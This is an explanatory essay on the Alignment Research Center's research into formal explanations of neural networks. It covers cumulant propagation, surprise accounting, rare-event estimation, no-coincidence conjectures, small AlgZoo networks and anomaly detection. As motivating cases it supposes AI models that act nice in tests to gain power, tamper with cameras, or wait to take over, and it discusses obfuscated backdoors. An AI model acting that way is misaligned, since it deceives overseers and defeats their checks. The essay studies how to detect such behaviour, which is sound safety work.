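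### Passing averages through the layers

A network handles continuous numbers instead of the circuit's bits, but the same method applies. The fixed function in each unit is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ARC's estimators start from a description of the inputs as a whole, then work out a description of each layer's activations from the description of the layer before.

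Mean propagation tracks only the mean of each activation. This is exact for weighted sums but not for ReLUs. Suppose the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Mean propagation applies the ReLU to the input's mean, so it estimates a mean output of 0. The true mean is about 0.40, because the ReLU sets negative inputs to 0 and leaves positive inputs unchanged.

Covariance propagation also carries the variance of each activation and the covariance of every pair, and treats each layer's activations as a many-dimensional bell curve. It gets the average of 0.40 right and calculates that the variance falls to about 0.34. But the ReLU's output isn't a bell curve, because it is exactly zero half the time. The method replaces it with a bell curve that has the right average and variance before moving to the next layer, which loses all other information about its shape.

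That can lose something important. Take the earlier example of three activations that are each +1 or −1 and whose product is always +1. Their averages and covariances are all zero, so covariance propagation treats them as unrelated. What it misses is a third-order cumulant. Cumulants extend averages and covariances to larger groups:

- A single activation's first-order cumulant is its average.
- A pair's second-order cumulant is its covariance.
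- A trio's third-order cumulant is the average of the product of all three, minus everything that their averages and covariances already account for.

In this example the third-order cumulant is 1. For a bell curve, every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so these higher cumulants work as a series of corrections to the bell curve.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, set out the procedure for simple layered networks with random weights:

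1. Choose *K*, the highest order of cumulant to track.
2. Start with the inputs. They follow independent standard bell curves, so each has a variance of 1 and all the other cumulants are zero.
3. At each set of weights, combine the cumulants of each order according to the weights. This step adds no error of its own.
4. At each ReLU, replace the function with a Hermite expansion, which is a sum of polynomials that fits best where the bell curve puts most of its probability. Drop the high-degree terms, and calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
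5. At the output, report the first-order cumulant, which is the estimated average.

A larger *K* makes the method more accurate but requires more computation. A layer of 256 units has about 65,000 ordered pairs, 17 million trios and 4 billion groups of four. The covariance between two different units tends to shrink as a network gets wider, so the terms that the method drops soon become negligible. But a unit's variance doesn't shrink, so dropping terms there would cause a lasting error. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle groups that include the same unit more than once. With this correction, the method beats random sampling on random networks that are wide enough.

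The estimator has not needed an explanation so far, because it tracks every cumulant up to order *K* and random weights have no further structure to point out. An explanation becomes useful when tracking all of these cumulants takes too much compute, or when the important relationship involves, say, forty activations at once. The explanation can then list the groups of activations worth tracking, and the estimator sets every other cumulant to zero, as the 2022 paper describes. A formal explanation of a network could therefore be just a very long list of groups of activations.

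But presuming independence by setting everything else to zero can give impossible results when quantities are partly related. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of *X* with *Y* is 0.9, and so is that of *Y* with *Z*, but the explanation leaves out the covariance of *X* with *Z*. If the estimator sets that covariance to zero, it calculates that the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² is −1.2, although a square can't be negative. *X* and *Z* must be related, because both follow *Y* closely. Guessing a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives a sensible average of 0.42. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues could fix this problem for pairs, but they didn't know how to fix it for larger groups without an exponential increase in computing time.

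### Counting the coincidences

A search also needs a way to choose between explanations. ARC's first proposal was surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence is left:

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The Alignment Research Center works through an example of a circuit, built from AND, OR and NOT gates, that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. The gates look random, so without an explanation this is as surprising as calling 256 fair coin flips correctly. One bit is the surprise of calling one flip correctly, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

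Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could just as well have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so 256 TRUEs in a row now carry only about 106 bits of surprise, and the total falls to 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, and recording how the gates in the two halves match up takes another 22 bits. But anything OR its own negation is always TRUE, so no surprise remains about the behaviour, and the total falls to 23 bits.

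The two parts of the sum correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its limit, but here they are in the same unit, so one can trade them against each other. By this measure, checking every input is a poor explanation of the circuit. It is a valid proof, but each of its 256 steps just happens to work out, so it is as surprising as the fact it was supposed to explain. Such a lookup table is acceptable only when there is no better explanation. To judge whether a better one might exist, ARC would compare the sum with the amount of selection that went into making the circuit. If the two match, there is no reason to keep looking.

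Surprise accounting would also help the detector. In the four-bit circuit, describing what happens when *t* is on adds bits to the explanation without saving any elsewhere, because *t* is never on in the reference data. The explanation with the fewest total bits therefore leaves that description out, as the detector requires.

The difficulty is deciding how much to penalize each part of an explanation. One can count the choices in a circuit made of gates, but it is less clear how large the penalty should be for a covariance of 0.37 between two activations. The original version in the 2022 paper penalized only the explanation's length, and Christiano and colleagues said there that this couldn't be quite right. ARC has since moved to a standard that is easier to test, which compares an explanation's performance with that of random sampling.

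### Estimating what sampling would never find

Outperforming random sampling matters most for rare events. *Low probability estimation* means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in samples. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists it as one of two broad uses for formal explanations. If a model does something catastrophic once in a trillion inputs, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, and developers can't train the behaviour away if they always measure its frequency as zero.

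The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how knowing a model's structure can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the chance of a rare event. Suppose a program checks a model's outputs for catastrophes, and by looking inside it we find that it reports one only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one in a million inputs, and we know from the model's structure that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. If we use the structure, about three million runs are enough, a million or so for each condition, and fewer if we also understand why each condition is rare.

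However, this estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a common cause triggers all three together, catastrophes happen once in a million inputs, a trillion times more often than estimated. An explanation that missed the common cause would repeat the mistake of treating *a* and *b* as unrelated, with far worse consequences. It would be worse than having no estimate, because it would make the model look safe.

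### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that, with a suitable explanation, an estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling. The symbol *M* denotes a type of network, and θ denotes its weights. The network takes two inputs, *c* and *x*, and the estimator estimates the network's average output over random *x* for a given *c*. The number ε sets the precision.

The matching sampling principle claims that every type of network *M* has an estimator that works for any weights θ. For each θ there is an explanation π, no longer than the weights themselves up to a constant factor, with which the estimator meets three conditions at every ε:

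1. *Run time.* It takes no longer, again up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. *Squared error.* Averaged over random *c*, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This is the error one would expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
3. *Mechanistic.* It deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator gets the time of about 10,000 runs and has to be as accurate as 10,000 samples.

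The variable *c*, for "context", stops π from simply containing the answer. A context of 100 bits gives about 10³⁰ different averages, and π must be fixed before one is chosen at random. π can't list them all, so it has to contain something about how the network works. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts because a context could encode a program that is very hard to analyse, and the estimator would have to analyse it without an explanation.

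Structure can let an estimator do much better than sampling, but ARC asks it only to match sampling because some circuits have little structure to use. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a naive estimate would be 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible reason for the difference is that some gates share inputs, as *a* and *b* do, and π can include that fact. Alternatively, only ten of the bits might matter, and slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 patterns might give a 1 by chance. Then π can only identify those ten bits, and the estimator has to try the patterns one by one. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling in cases like this will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure.

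The principle as stated is only that a good explanation exists, which is little use to someone who can't find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, which treats training as a procedure that turns a random seed into a finished network. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. ARC conjectures that every training procedure has a matching explaining procedure that uses the same seed, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and produces π. The estimator's accuracy is now averaged over seeds as well as contexts. The conjecture formalizes ARC's plan to record structure during training. Whether trained networks have explanations this compact is a separate question.

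The estimator doesn't have to be able to check π. ARC defends this with the example of a training procedure that tries huge numbers of random networks and keeps one whose average output is extreme by pure luck. A program that tracked the search can record that this network's average is extreme, but it can't give a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the record without checking it. Anyone can check a proof without knowing where it came from, but people relying on one of these estimates would have to trust the whole process that produced the explanation.

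The principle also covers only part of the detection recipe. It guarantees good estimates of averages, which the search for Π needs, but guarantees nothing about a single strange input *x*\*. Even a complete proof of the principle therefore wouldn't by itself produce a detector.

### What counts as mechanistic?

"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Without that requirement, the principle would be trivially true, because random sampling already meets the limits on time and error.

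The Alignment Research Center's rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 20 input bits, and so about a million possible inputs, and a simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. Without an explanation of the pattern, a mechanistic estimator can adjust only for the 100 inputs tested, so its estimate is about 0.0001.

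ARC accepts that a hundred 1s in a row are overwhelming evidence that there is a reason for the pattern, but argues that they don't show what the reason is. A network whose code had been scrambled beyond all analysis would produce the same hundred 1s, so the sample can't contain much information about how the network works. Inferring behavior on untested inputs from behavior on tested ones also fails if a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. ARC applies the rule to the parts of a network too, so an estimator may not assume that two units are correlated in general just because they were correlated in a sample.

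Under the rule, an estimator may choose at random which parts of a network to examine closely, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of the rest. A deterministic program can still break the rule. If it runs the network on a fixed list of well-spread inputs and averages the results, it is sampling in the sense that ARC objects to. The contest entry by skye_nygaard worked much like this.

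## Do trained networks have explanations compact enough to find?

An estimator of the kind ARC wants needs an explanation to work from, and so far nothing guarantees that a trained network has a usable one. The plan depends on three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Existence.* Whenever a network does something surprising, its weights contain a reason.
- *Size.* A description of that reason needs no more numbers than the network itself, or not many more.
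- *Cost.* A computer can find the description for about the price of training the network.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, a scrambled program may have a short explanation that nobody could recover.

### Coincidences in mathematics

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its case that compact explanations exist on mathematics, not on experience with networks. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* builds on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why his colleagues feel sure of things they can't prove. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, for instance, that would be an outrageous coincidence unless something caused it. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that such apparent coincidences always have a reason. The reason need not be a proof, but it should make a mathematician say "Oh, I get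 it now". ARC adds that the reason should be reasonably short. A network with a low loss is also a coincidence in this sense, because random weights would almost never do so well.

The twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do, is a good example for ARC. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, expects any proof to be incredibly long, but the heuristic argument takes a few lines. Near *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, so under the presumption of independence, *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime about one time in (ln *x*)², up to a constant factor that accounts for the known connections between them. Since (ln *x*)² grows far more slowly than *x*, these chances, added over all *x*, sum to infinity. Nobody knows of anything that would make twin primes run out despite this.

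People also find coincidences because they look for them, so the principle needs a rule for what counts as outrageous. Hilton proposes counting the bits needed to specify a coincidence. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen by luck. ARC claims that coincidences have reasons only when they happen much more often than luck would explain.

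Matolcsi's worst case for the principle is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Beyond sizes 1 and 2, these grids can exist only at sizes divisible by 4, and the conjecture is that one exists at every such size. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. He wrote that ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation. He called that commitment awkward for a foundation of an alignment agenda.

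The evidence for the conjecture has since grown. For about twenty years, the smallest unsettled size was 668. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and two collaborators posted matrices for 668 and the other eleven unsettled sizes below 2000, which they had found with the help of the company's AI, Claude. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, points out that anyone can check such a matrix with about 20 lines of code, but that a huge grid of plus and minus signs gives almost no insight. The announcement didn't explain the method. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, verified all twelve matrices and worked out their structure. They list 95 sizes up to 10,000 that are still unsettled, starting with 2396.

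A rough calculation shows why the conjecture is awkward for ARC. At size 668 there are about 2 to the power 446,000 ways to fill in the grid. Each of the nearly 223,000 pairs of rows must agree in exactly half of its places, and a random pair does so about one time in 32. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices would be around 2 to the power −670,000, so we would expect none to exist.

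That estimate changes completely when the grid has structure. All twelve new matrices use versions of a recipe that builds the grid from four blocks. In its basic form, each row of a block is the previous row shifted by one place, so a single row determines the whole block. At size 668 this leaves 668 signs to choose and only 83 conditions to meet. Each condition holds by luck about one time in 16, so the expected number of solutions is roughly 10¹⁰⁰. ARC hopes an explanation can supply this kind of correction. But it doesn't account for the whole conjecture. The recipe always leaves about eight free signs per condition, while each condition gets harder to meet by luck as the grid grows. By a size of around 170,000, the expected number of solutions from this recipe has also fallen below one.

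So there is still no known reason why Hadamard matrices should exist at every size. Mathematicians seem to believe the conjecture partly because so many sizes have worked, but ARC doesn't allow that kind of inference from samples in its estimators. This case is an exception, though. Matolcsi says that he and his colleagues looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a short heuristic argument. He also had doubts about the Basel problem (why 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on adds up to π²/6) and Jacobi's formula for the number of ways to write a number as a sum of four squares. Without a formal language for such arguments, nobody can measure whether the simplest explanation is as simple as the statement it explains.

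### A version that someone could refute

This principle is hard to argue about because it is so informal, so Neyman proposed a precise version for ARC, called the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It is about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

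With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property, though. For example, a circuit that flips every bit obviously has it, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

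The conjecture is that there is a fast program *V*, called a verifier, which takes a circuit and a piece of advice π and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property *P*, there is some π of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of the circuit) that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no π makes *V* accept.

The remaining 1% makes the conjecture believable. Because *V* may wrongly accept some circuits, π can be strong evidence without being a proof. If the second condition covered every circuit that lacks *P*, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP roughly means that whenever a search has no solution, a short proof can show it. The Alignment Research Center thinks the conjecture would probably still hold if π could be only slightly longer than the circuit, which would support the claim about size too.

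ARC's first attempt used circuits that output 1 on every input. That was too easy, because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs without needing any advice. With property *P*, counterexamples can be too rare for sampling to find.

The conjecture appears to be open. Neyman reported that in experiments on small reversible circuits with the property, the reason was immediately obvious from looking at the circuit. That is mildly encouraging, but reasons are easier to find in small circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms. Refuting one of the strong forms would then count against the weak one too. In the informal notes *refuting NCP*, awestover expects the principle to hold for many roughly compressible systems, for "dumb reasons",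 but not in general.

ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Evidence for it would then have to come from a specific verifier that people try and fail to break. The conjecture could still be refuted, and ARC has said that a refutation might make it lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

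Random circuits are also very different from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, studied a closer case and worked out when a wide network with random weights behaves like a random function. An unlikely pattern in the network's outputs is a real coincidence only when the network behaves this way.

When two unrelated inputs pass through such a network with ReLUs, the correlation between their outputs is about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. It keeps rising toward 1, so a deep network of this kind gives almost the same output for every input. This happens because a ReLU's output averages 0.40 on bell-curve inputs, and this shared positive average makes the outputs for any two inputs more alike. If we subtract 0.40 from every ReLU, the correlation falls with each layer,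 such as from 0.50 to 0.43 to 0.36. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the fixed function in each unit is nonlinear and averages zero. The S-shaped function tanh, another common choice, meets both conditions without adjustment.

They then state a no-coincidence conjecture for random tanh networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs, but are agnostic about whether it is true. The supposedly rare property is that no input made up of +1s and −1s gives an output in which every number is negative. The conjecture seems to need a repair as written, because this property isn't rare. There are 2ⁿ such inputs and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so a random network has one input that does so on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have none, and no verifier could accept all of those while rejecting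 99% of random networks. Defining the property over only half of the outputs would make it rare.

### How large may an explanation be?

The size of a large network counts against any attempt to understand it fully. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 fills 350 gigabytes, while a long book fills about one megabyte. An explanation short enough for a person to read would have to leave out nearly everything, and a lot of what a network learns, such as names, dates and spellings, won't compress much further.

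This is a strong argument against complete explanations in human terms. It matters much less to ARC, which allows an explanation to contain as many numbers as the model. But a copy of the weights also meets that limit and explains nothing, so the hard part is deciding what the explanation should contain.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) currently guesses that the advice for its estimators should be some form of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and any strange property of a network makes that program shorter. ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games with no training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce all its weights. In one sense, then, AlphaZero has a tiny explanation, but using it would mean repeating the whole training run.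 Progressively longer programs might give the same information progressively faster, and ARC suggests that a sequence of such programs could serve as the advice.

ARC calls these thoughts half-baked. It doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Which facts need a reason?

AlphaZero is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules of a board game are short. Language models learn from a world full of arbitrary facts, and Matolcsi thinks this is the most likely reason ARC's project would fail.

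His example of an empirical regularity is that GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". An explanation should accept this as a brute fact, because the history behind it (the 2008 election, the economic conditions that led to it, and so on back to the Big Bang) is not in the network.

But a model that behaves nicely whenever a tester asks it to has also learned this from its training. An explanation that accepts "it behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact is useless for alignment, because the nice behaviour could be deceptive. Suppose the model wants power and has worked out that pretending to be nice in tests will help it get power. In that case, ARC needs an explanation that breaks the behaviour down into that motive and that reasoning. There has to be a line between facts like "Obama", which an explanation can leave unexplained, and good behaviour, which it can't, but nobody can say where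 that line falls.

When Matolcsi was there, ARC wanted to score how important each thing was to explain, rather than draw a sharp line between what needed explaining and what didn't. It would then search for explanations with a fixed budget, set as a percentage of the computation used for training. The search would find the most important and most easily explained parts first. ARC hoped that by the time the budget ran out, the search would have explained every part of the model's behaviour that could hide deception. This plan depends on the score, and Matolcsi doubts that a suitable one is possible even in principle.

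He illustrates the difficulty with a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts in its decisions, but has not learned any connection between them. By most intuitive standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But a score that rewards this would lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model doesn't contain. The search could pursue such connections without limit. It could use far more compute than training did, and it might never find the deception.

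Searching only the model's own thinking and ignoring its picture of the world wouldn't solve this. Matolcsi gives several reasons:

- The two are probably not easy to separate.
- Some facts about the world matter. To estimate how likely a model is to meet a signal that would trigger a coup, one has to explain what it expects to see once it is in use.
- A model's thinking may have causes that the model doesn't know either, just as people don't know the causes of much of their own psychology.

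He concludes that the score would probably have to reward explaining only what the model itself knows. He worries that this doesn't make sense, because it treats the network too much like a person. At the time, ARC was studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and asking what such a network "understands" would be nonsensical.

ARC's other idea was to start from catastrophes and work backwards. Suppose people trust a weaker model that, given enough time, can reliably judge whether any action of a stronger, untrusted model would be catastrophic. The weaker model is too slow to check every action, but researchers could treat the two models as a single network and look for an explanation of why its verdict is so rarely "catastrophic". That explanation could mostly leave out names and falling apples, and the search could concentrate on whatever in the stronger model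 affects the verdict. Matolcsi agrees that this might make the problem easier in theory. In practice, he says, ARC had no plan for tracing the verdict back into the stronger model, and he didn't feel much closer to a solution with the trusted model than without it.

The model's success can also depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or the people it talks to. Analyzing the weights can't recover the contents of the internet. ARC concluded that the explanation should contain as much information about these things as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with ARC's aim of explaining why the model actually succeeds, rather than why it predicts that it will.

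ARC has since given a partial answer. It says it is fine to learn about the outside world from samples, because nobody optimised the world to look good to us, whereas training did optimise the weights to look good and may have optimised them to fool us. For example, we can only find out how often people ask a chatbot for homework help by counting. This division is sensible when the data come from nature or ordinary users, but less reassuring when the model's inputs come from other AI systems. It also doesn't settle which of the facts stored in the weights need a reason.

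### Explanations that rest on goals

Matolcsi expects to find food on the shelves at the store, even though he doesn't know where the store buys it or how it gets there. His explanation is that the store has fairly competent employees whose job is to stock the shelves. He sees no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents, so he expects any explanation of an AI's effects on the world to contain steps like this.

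The same reasoning applies to the AI that guards the diamond. The AI is very competent and its goal is for the cameras to show a diamond, so they will show one. This explains the footage equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras, so the explanation has to include the details of the AI's plan. But if the AI hires people or designs another AI to help it, explaining their behavior by their goals raises the same problem, because they too might achieve those goals by tampering. An explanation that relies too much on goals is useless for detection, but one that never mentions them would be impossibly long. Matolcsi knew of no rule for how much an explanation can rely on goals. He expected ARC to answer again that the explanation only needs to contain as much knowledge as the AI has, but he never understood how to put that into practice.

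### Does training already solve the problem?

One commenter on Matolcsi's posts replied that the same objection would seem to rule out ordinary machine learning. A network doesn't have enough weights to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so it has to compress those facts into something general while still memorising "Obama" as a special case. Developers choose a loss, and training settles these trade-offs as it reduces the loss, without anyone specifying which facts belong in which group. Perhaps a good score for explanations could work in parallel with training, treating a fact as basic only to the extent that it is basic in the model. Deception would then not count as basic, because a deceptive model's behaviour comes from a goal.

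Matolcsi wasn't convinced. He thinks of training as favouring simple models that fit the data, so he isn't very surprised that it divides a network's capacity sensibly. But a preference for simplicity doesn't get rid of scheming. ARC's score would have to ensure that the search always explains scheming, even though doing so neither accounts for the model's performance nor makes the explanation simpler. It would also have to ensure that the search leaves out everything else that is irrelevant to performance. He didn't see how any score could do both.

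The reply does show that nobody needs to sort facts by hand. But Matolcsi's answer identifies a real difference between the two problems. Suppose a score let an explanation list any regularity in the training data for a small fixed penalty. It would favour the entry "it behaves nicely when asked", because that one entry covers every test. Tracing the behaviour to a hidden motive takes more entries and doesn't improve the estimate for any of those tests. This choice doesn't arise in training, which only has to produce the behaviour. If the network computes its good behaviour from a motive, a score that forced explanations to follow the computation might avoid the problem, but that again relies on the missing definition of "mechanistic".

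Developers spend most of a language model's training on predicting the next word, and only later give it a task such as guarding a vault. If the search for an explanation runs alongside training, it has to start with an explanation of why the model predicts text well. That explanation must be general enough to adapt easily to whatever the model learns later. Matolcsi accepts that this is possible in theory, since the model's own abilities carry over in the same way, but he finds it very daunting.

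### Scrambled weights

Even if the score were perfect, the explanation might be impossible to find in the finished weights. Suppose two programs of the same length give the same output for every input. One behaves well for the ordinary reason. The other first works out whether it could get away with misbehaving, and behaves well because it always concludes that it couldn't. If either program were scrambled using what cryptographers call indistinguishability obfuscation, no feasible analysis of the result could tell which program it came from, and so why it behaves well.

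Neural networks are programs, so the same applies to them. In the worst case, someone could cryptographically obfuscate an arbitrary AI model, a point Dunbar and Aaronson credit to two earlier papers. ARC's founder, Christiano, wrote one of these, *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), with three colleagues.

Obfuscation is also a possible objection to the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore how to obfuscate any circuit by rewriting it as a reversible circuit and then making many small random changes that don't affect what it computes, such as inserting a gate followed by its inverse. Obfuscating a circuit with property *P* this way should produce a circuit that looks random but still has *P*.

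But the advice can list the changes, so this isn't a counterexample. The verifier undoes the changes one by one until it reaches the original circuit, where the reason is easier to see. An explanation of reasonable length therefore exists, but nobody who has only the finished circuit could find it.

The person who scrambled the circuit could have written down the list along the way. ARC's plan to record a network's structure during training is based on this reasoning.

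Developers can already save the training data, code and random seed, which together reproduce the network exactly. But as with AlphaZero, the difficulty is turning this record into something a fast estimator can use. ARC has no complete list of the kinds of structure that can appear in a network and no settled way to write them down. Training also adjusts a huge number of weights a little at each step, so its record won't look much like a list of inserted gates. It is still a guess that watching training would make explanations practical to find.

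### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

Some networks are small enough for people to check the claims by hand. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC has longest studied the networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. ARC wants to explain such a network by deducing its accuracy from its weights.

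The smallest network ARC describes has 10 weights and takes two numbers, so its task is just to pick the smaller one. It has two hidden units, which it updates after each number. In a perfect version that ARC built by hand, one unit ends up holding the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't, and the other holds the reverse. Given 3 and then 1, the units end up holding 2 and 0. This means the first number is larger, so the network outputs the second position.

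The trained network does almost the same thing, but its weights are slightly out of balance, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are nearly equal. Its ReLUs divide the inputs into six regions, and within each the comparison is a weighted difference of the two numbers. In two of the regions, the weights on the two numbers match only to about one part in 2,048. ARC deduced from this an error rate of around 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

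ARC also scored the explanation by surprise accounting, which adds up the coincidences that the explanation has to assume:

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether 4 of them were larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which number has the larger weight in 4 of the regions | 4 bits |
| That the weights in the other 2 regions match to one part in 2,048 (11 bits each) | 22 bits |
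| Total | 40 bits |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection training needed to produce this network, so it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. All three claims therefore look right for this network, though people rather than an algorithm found the explanation.

The method was close to brute force, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. For this network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Its accuracy estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure. ARC used what it learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

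The third network has 432 weights and 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC put substantial effort into explaining it and couldn't do so fully, but did work out roughly what five of the units do. One holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest one. A second holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that. The other three compare the latest number with the largest number so far, though two of them leave out one particular earlier number. ARC extended the idea to hand-build a 22-unit network that is right 99% of the time.

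But most of the other eleven units have many more connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to those in its hand-built one. ARC also ignored the approximation errors, which matter more as the units get more complicated. It knew quite a lot about the network but couldn't deduce the 95.3%.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) challenged others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. The method has to work on average over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, to stop an estimate from being right by luck. ARC says it would consider success on this network, or on most of the larger ones, a major breakthrough.

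At least two readers took up the challenge. One found a simple formula that predicts the activity of four units very well from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. He could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern, and he hadn't looked at ten of the units.

The other reader, Keane, found that disabling almost any unit badly hurts the network's accuracy, and that the network works differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. When he replaced all but the two largest numbers with zero, the network was always right, so its errors come from interference by the other eight. He later noticed that after a large number arrives, the ReLUs settle into a stable pattern of on and off. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps combine into a single linear calculation, which is much easier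 to analyse. Asked whether he could turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, he replied that he was getting close, and posted code that calculates the network's final state from the on-off pattern. Neither reader reported an estimate of the accuracy.

People have failed to explain this network's 432 weights despite spending far more effort on it than it took to train. This counts against the claim about how much effort it takes to find an explanation, though one may still exist. ARC regards this work as a warm-up for automatic methods, which is fair, because a method that works only by hand would be no use on a large model. ARC also says that understanding networks this small is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

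Before he saw any such result, Matolcsi said that a single method that could explain several small networks doing different tasks would surprise him and give him hope for more realistic cases. But these networks contain no facts such as "Obama" following "Barack". Their inputs are random numbers and their tasks have exact definitions, so in theory everything about their accuracy can be explained. ARC chose them partly for that reason, and Matolcsi feared that studying them would avoid the questions that worried him most.

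## Would a good explanation flag the right cases?

Even if a computer could find a good explanation for anything a network does, a detector built on such explanations would flag outputs with unusual causes, while its operators want to catch dangerous outputs. The detector could flag too many harmless outputs because their causes are unusual, or miss a dangerous output because its cause is the usual one. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, worries about both problems.

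### Harmless but unusual

Suppose the reference data contains no nanobot attacks on the vault. Then a robber sends in a swarm of nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place before it has left the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of the "usual" reason for the diamond staying in the vault could include this defence and still exclude tampering with the cameras.

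The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raised the same problem when it first proposed the method. It listed three ways for the diamond to look safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and the AI stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. If the reference data contain no attempted robberies, a detector that can distinguish tampering from a successful defence can probably also distinguish a successful defence from a case where nobody tried to steal the diamond. It would then flag the defence as readily as the tampering. A better explanation doesn't help, because a successful defence really is a new reason for the diamond to look safe.

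Matolcsi and his former colleagues disagree about how often false alarms would happen. He expects one whenever a robber brings a somewhat different drill, while they thought only something more outlandish would cause one. He isn't sure the disagreement means much, since nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

The best reason to side with his colleagues is that nearly every input is new in some way, and networks handle most of them. Mark Xu suggested in his interview with Filan (2023) that they do this by applying general methods. An AI journalist can report on a coup unlike any it has seen by describing what its cameras show, as it always does. The detector should flag the AI only if it starts making things up. Filan replied that an AI learning a new board game has to think about new things, so its reasoning is "the same" only at a very high level. At that level, an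 AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing when it takes over. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

Even very simple quantities can cause false alarms. The detector catches the AI that turns on people on day 50 because a check that gave the same result throughout training now gives a different one. If all the training data date from before 2024, the same rule raises an alarm on January 1, 2024.

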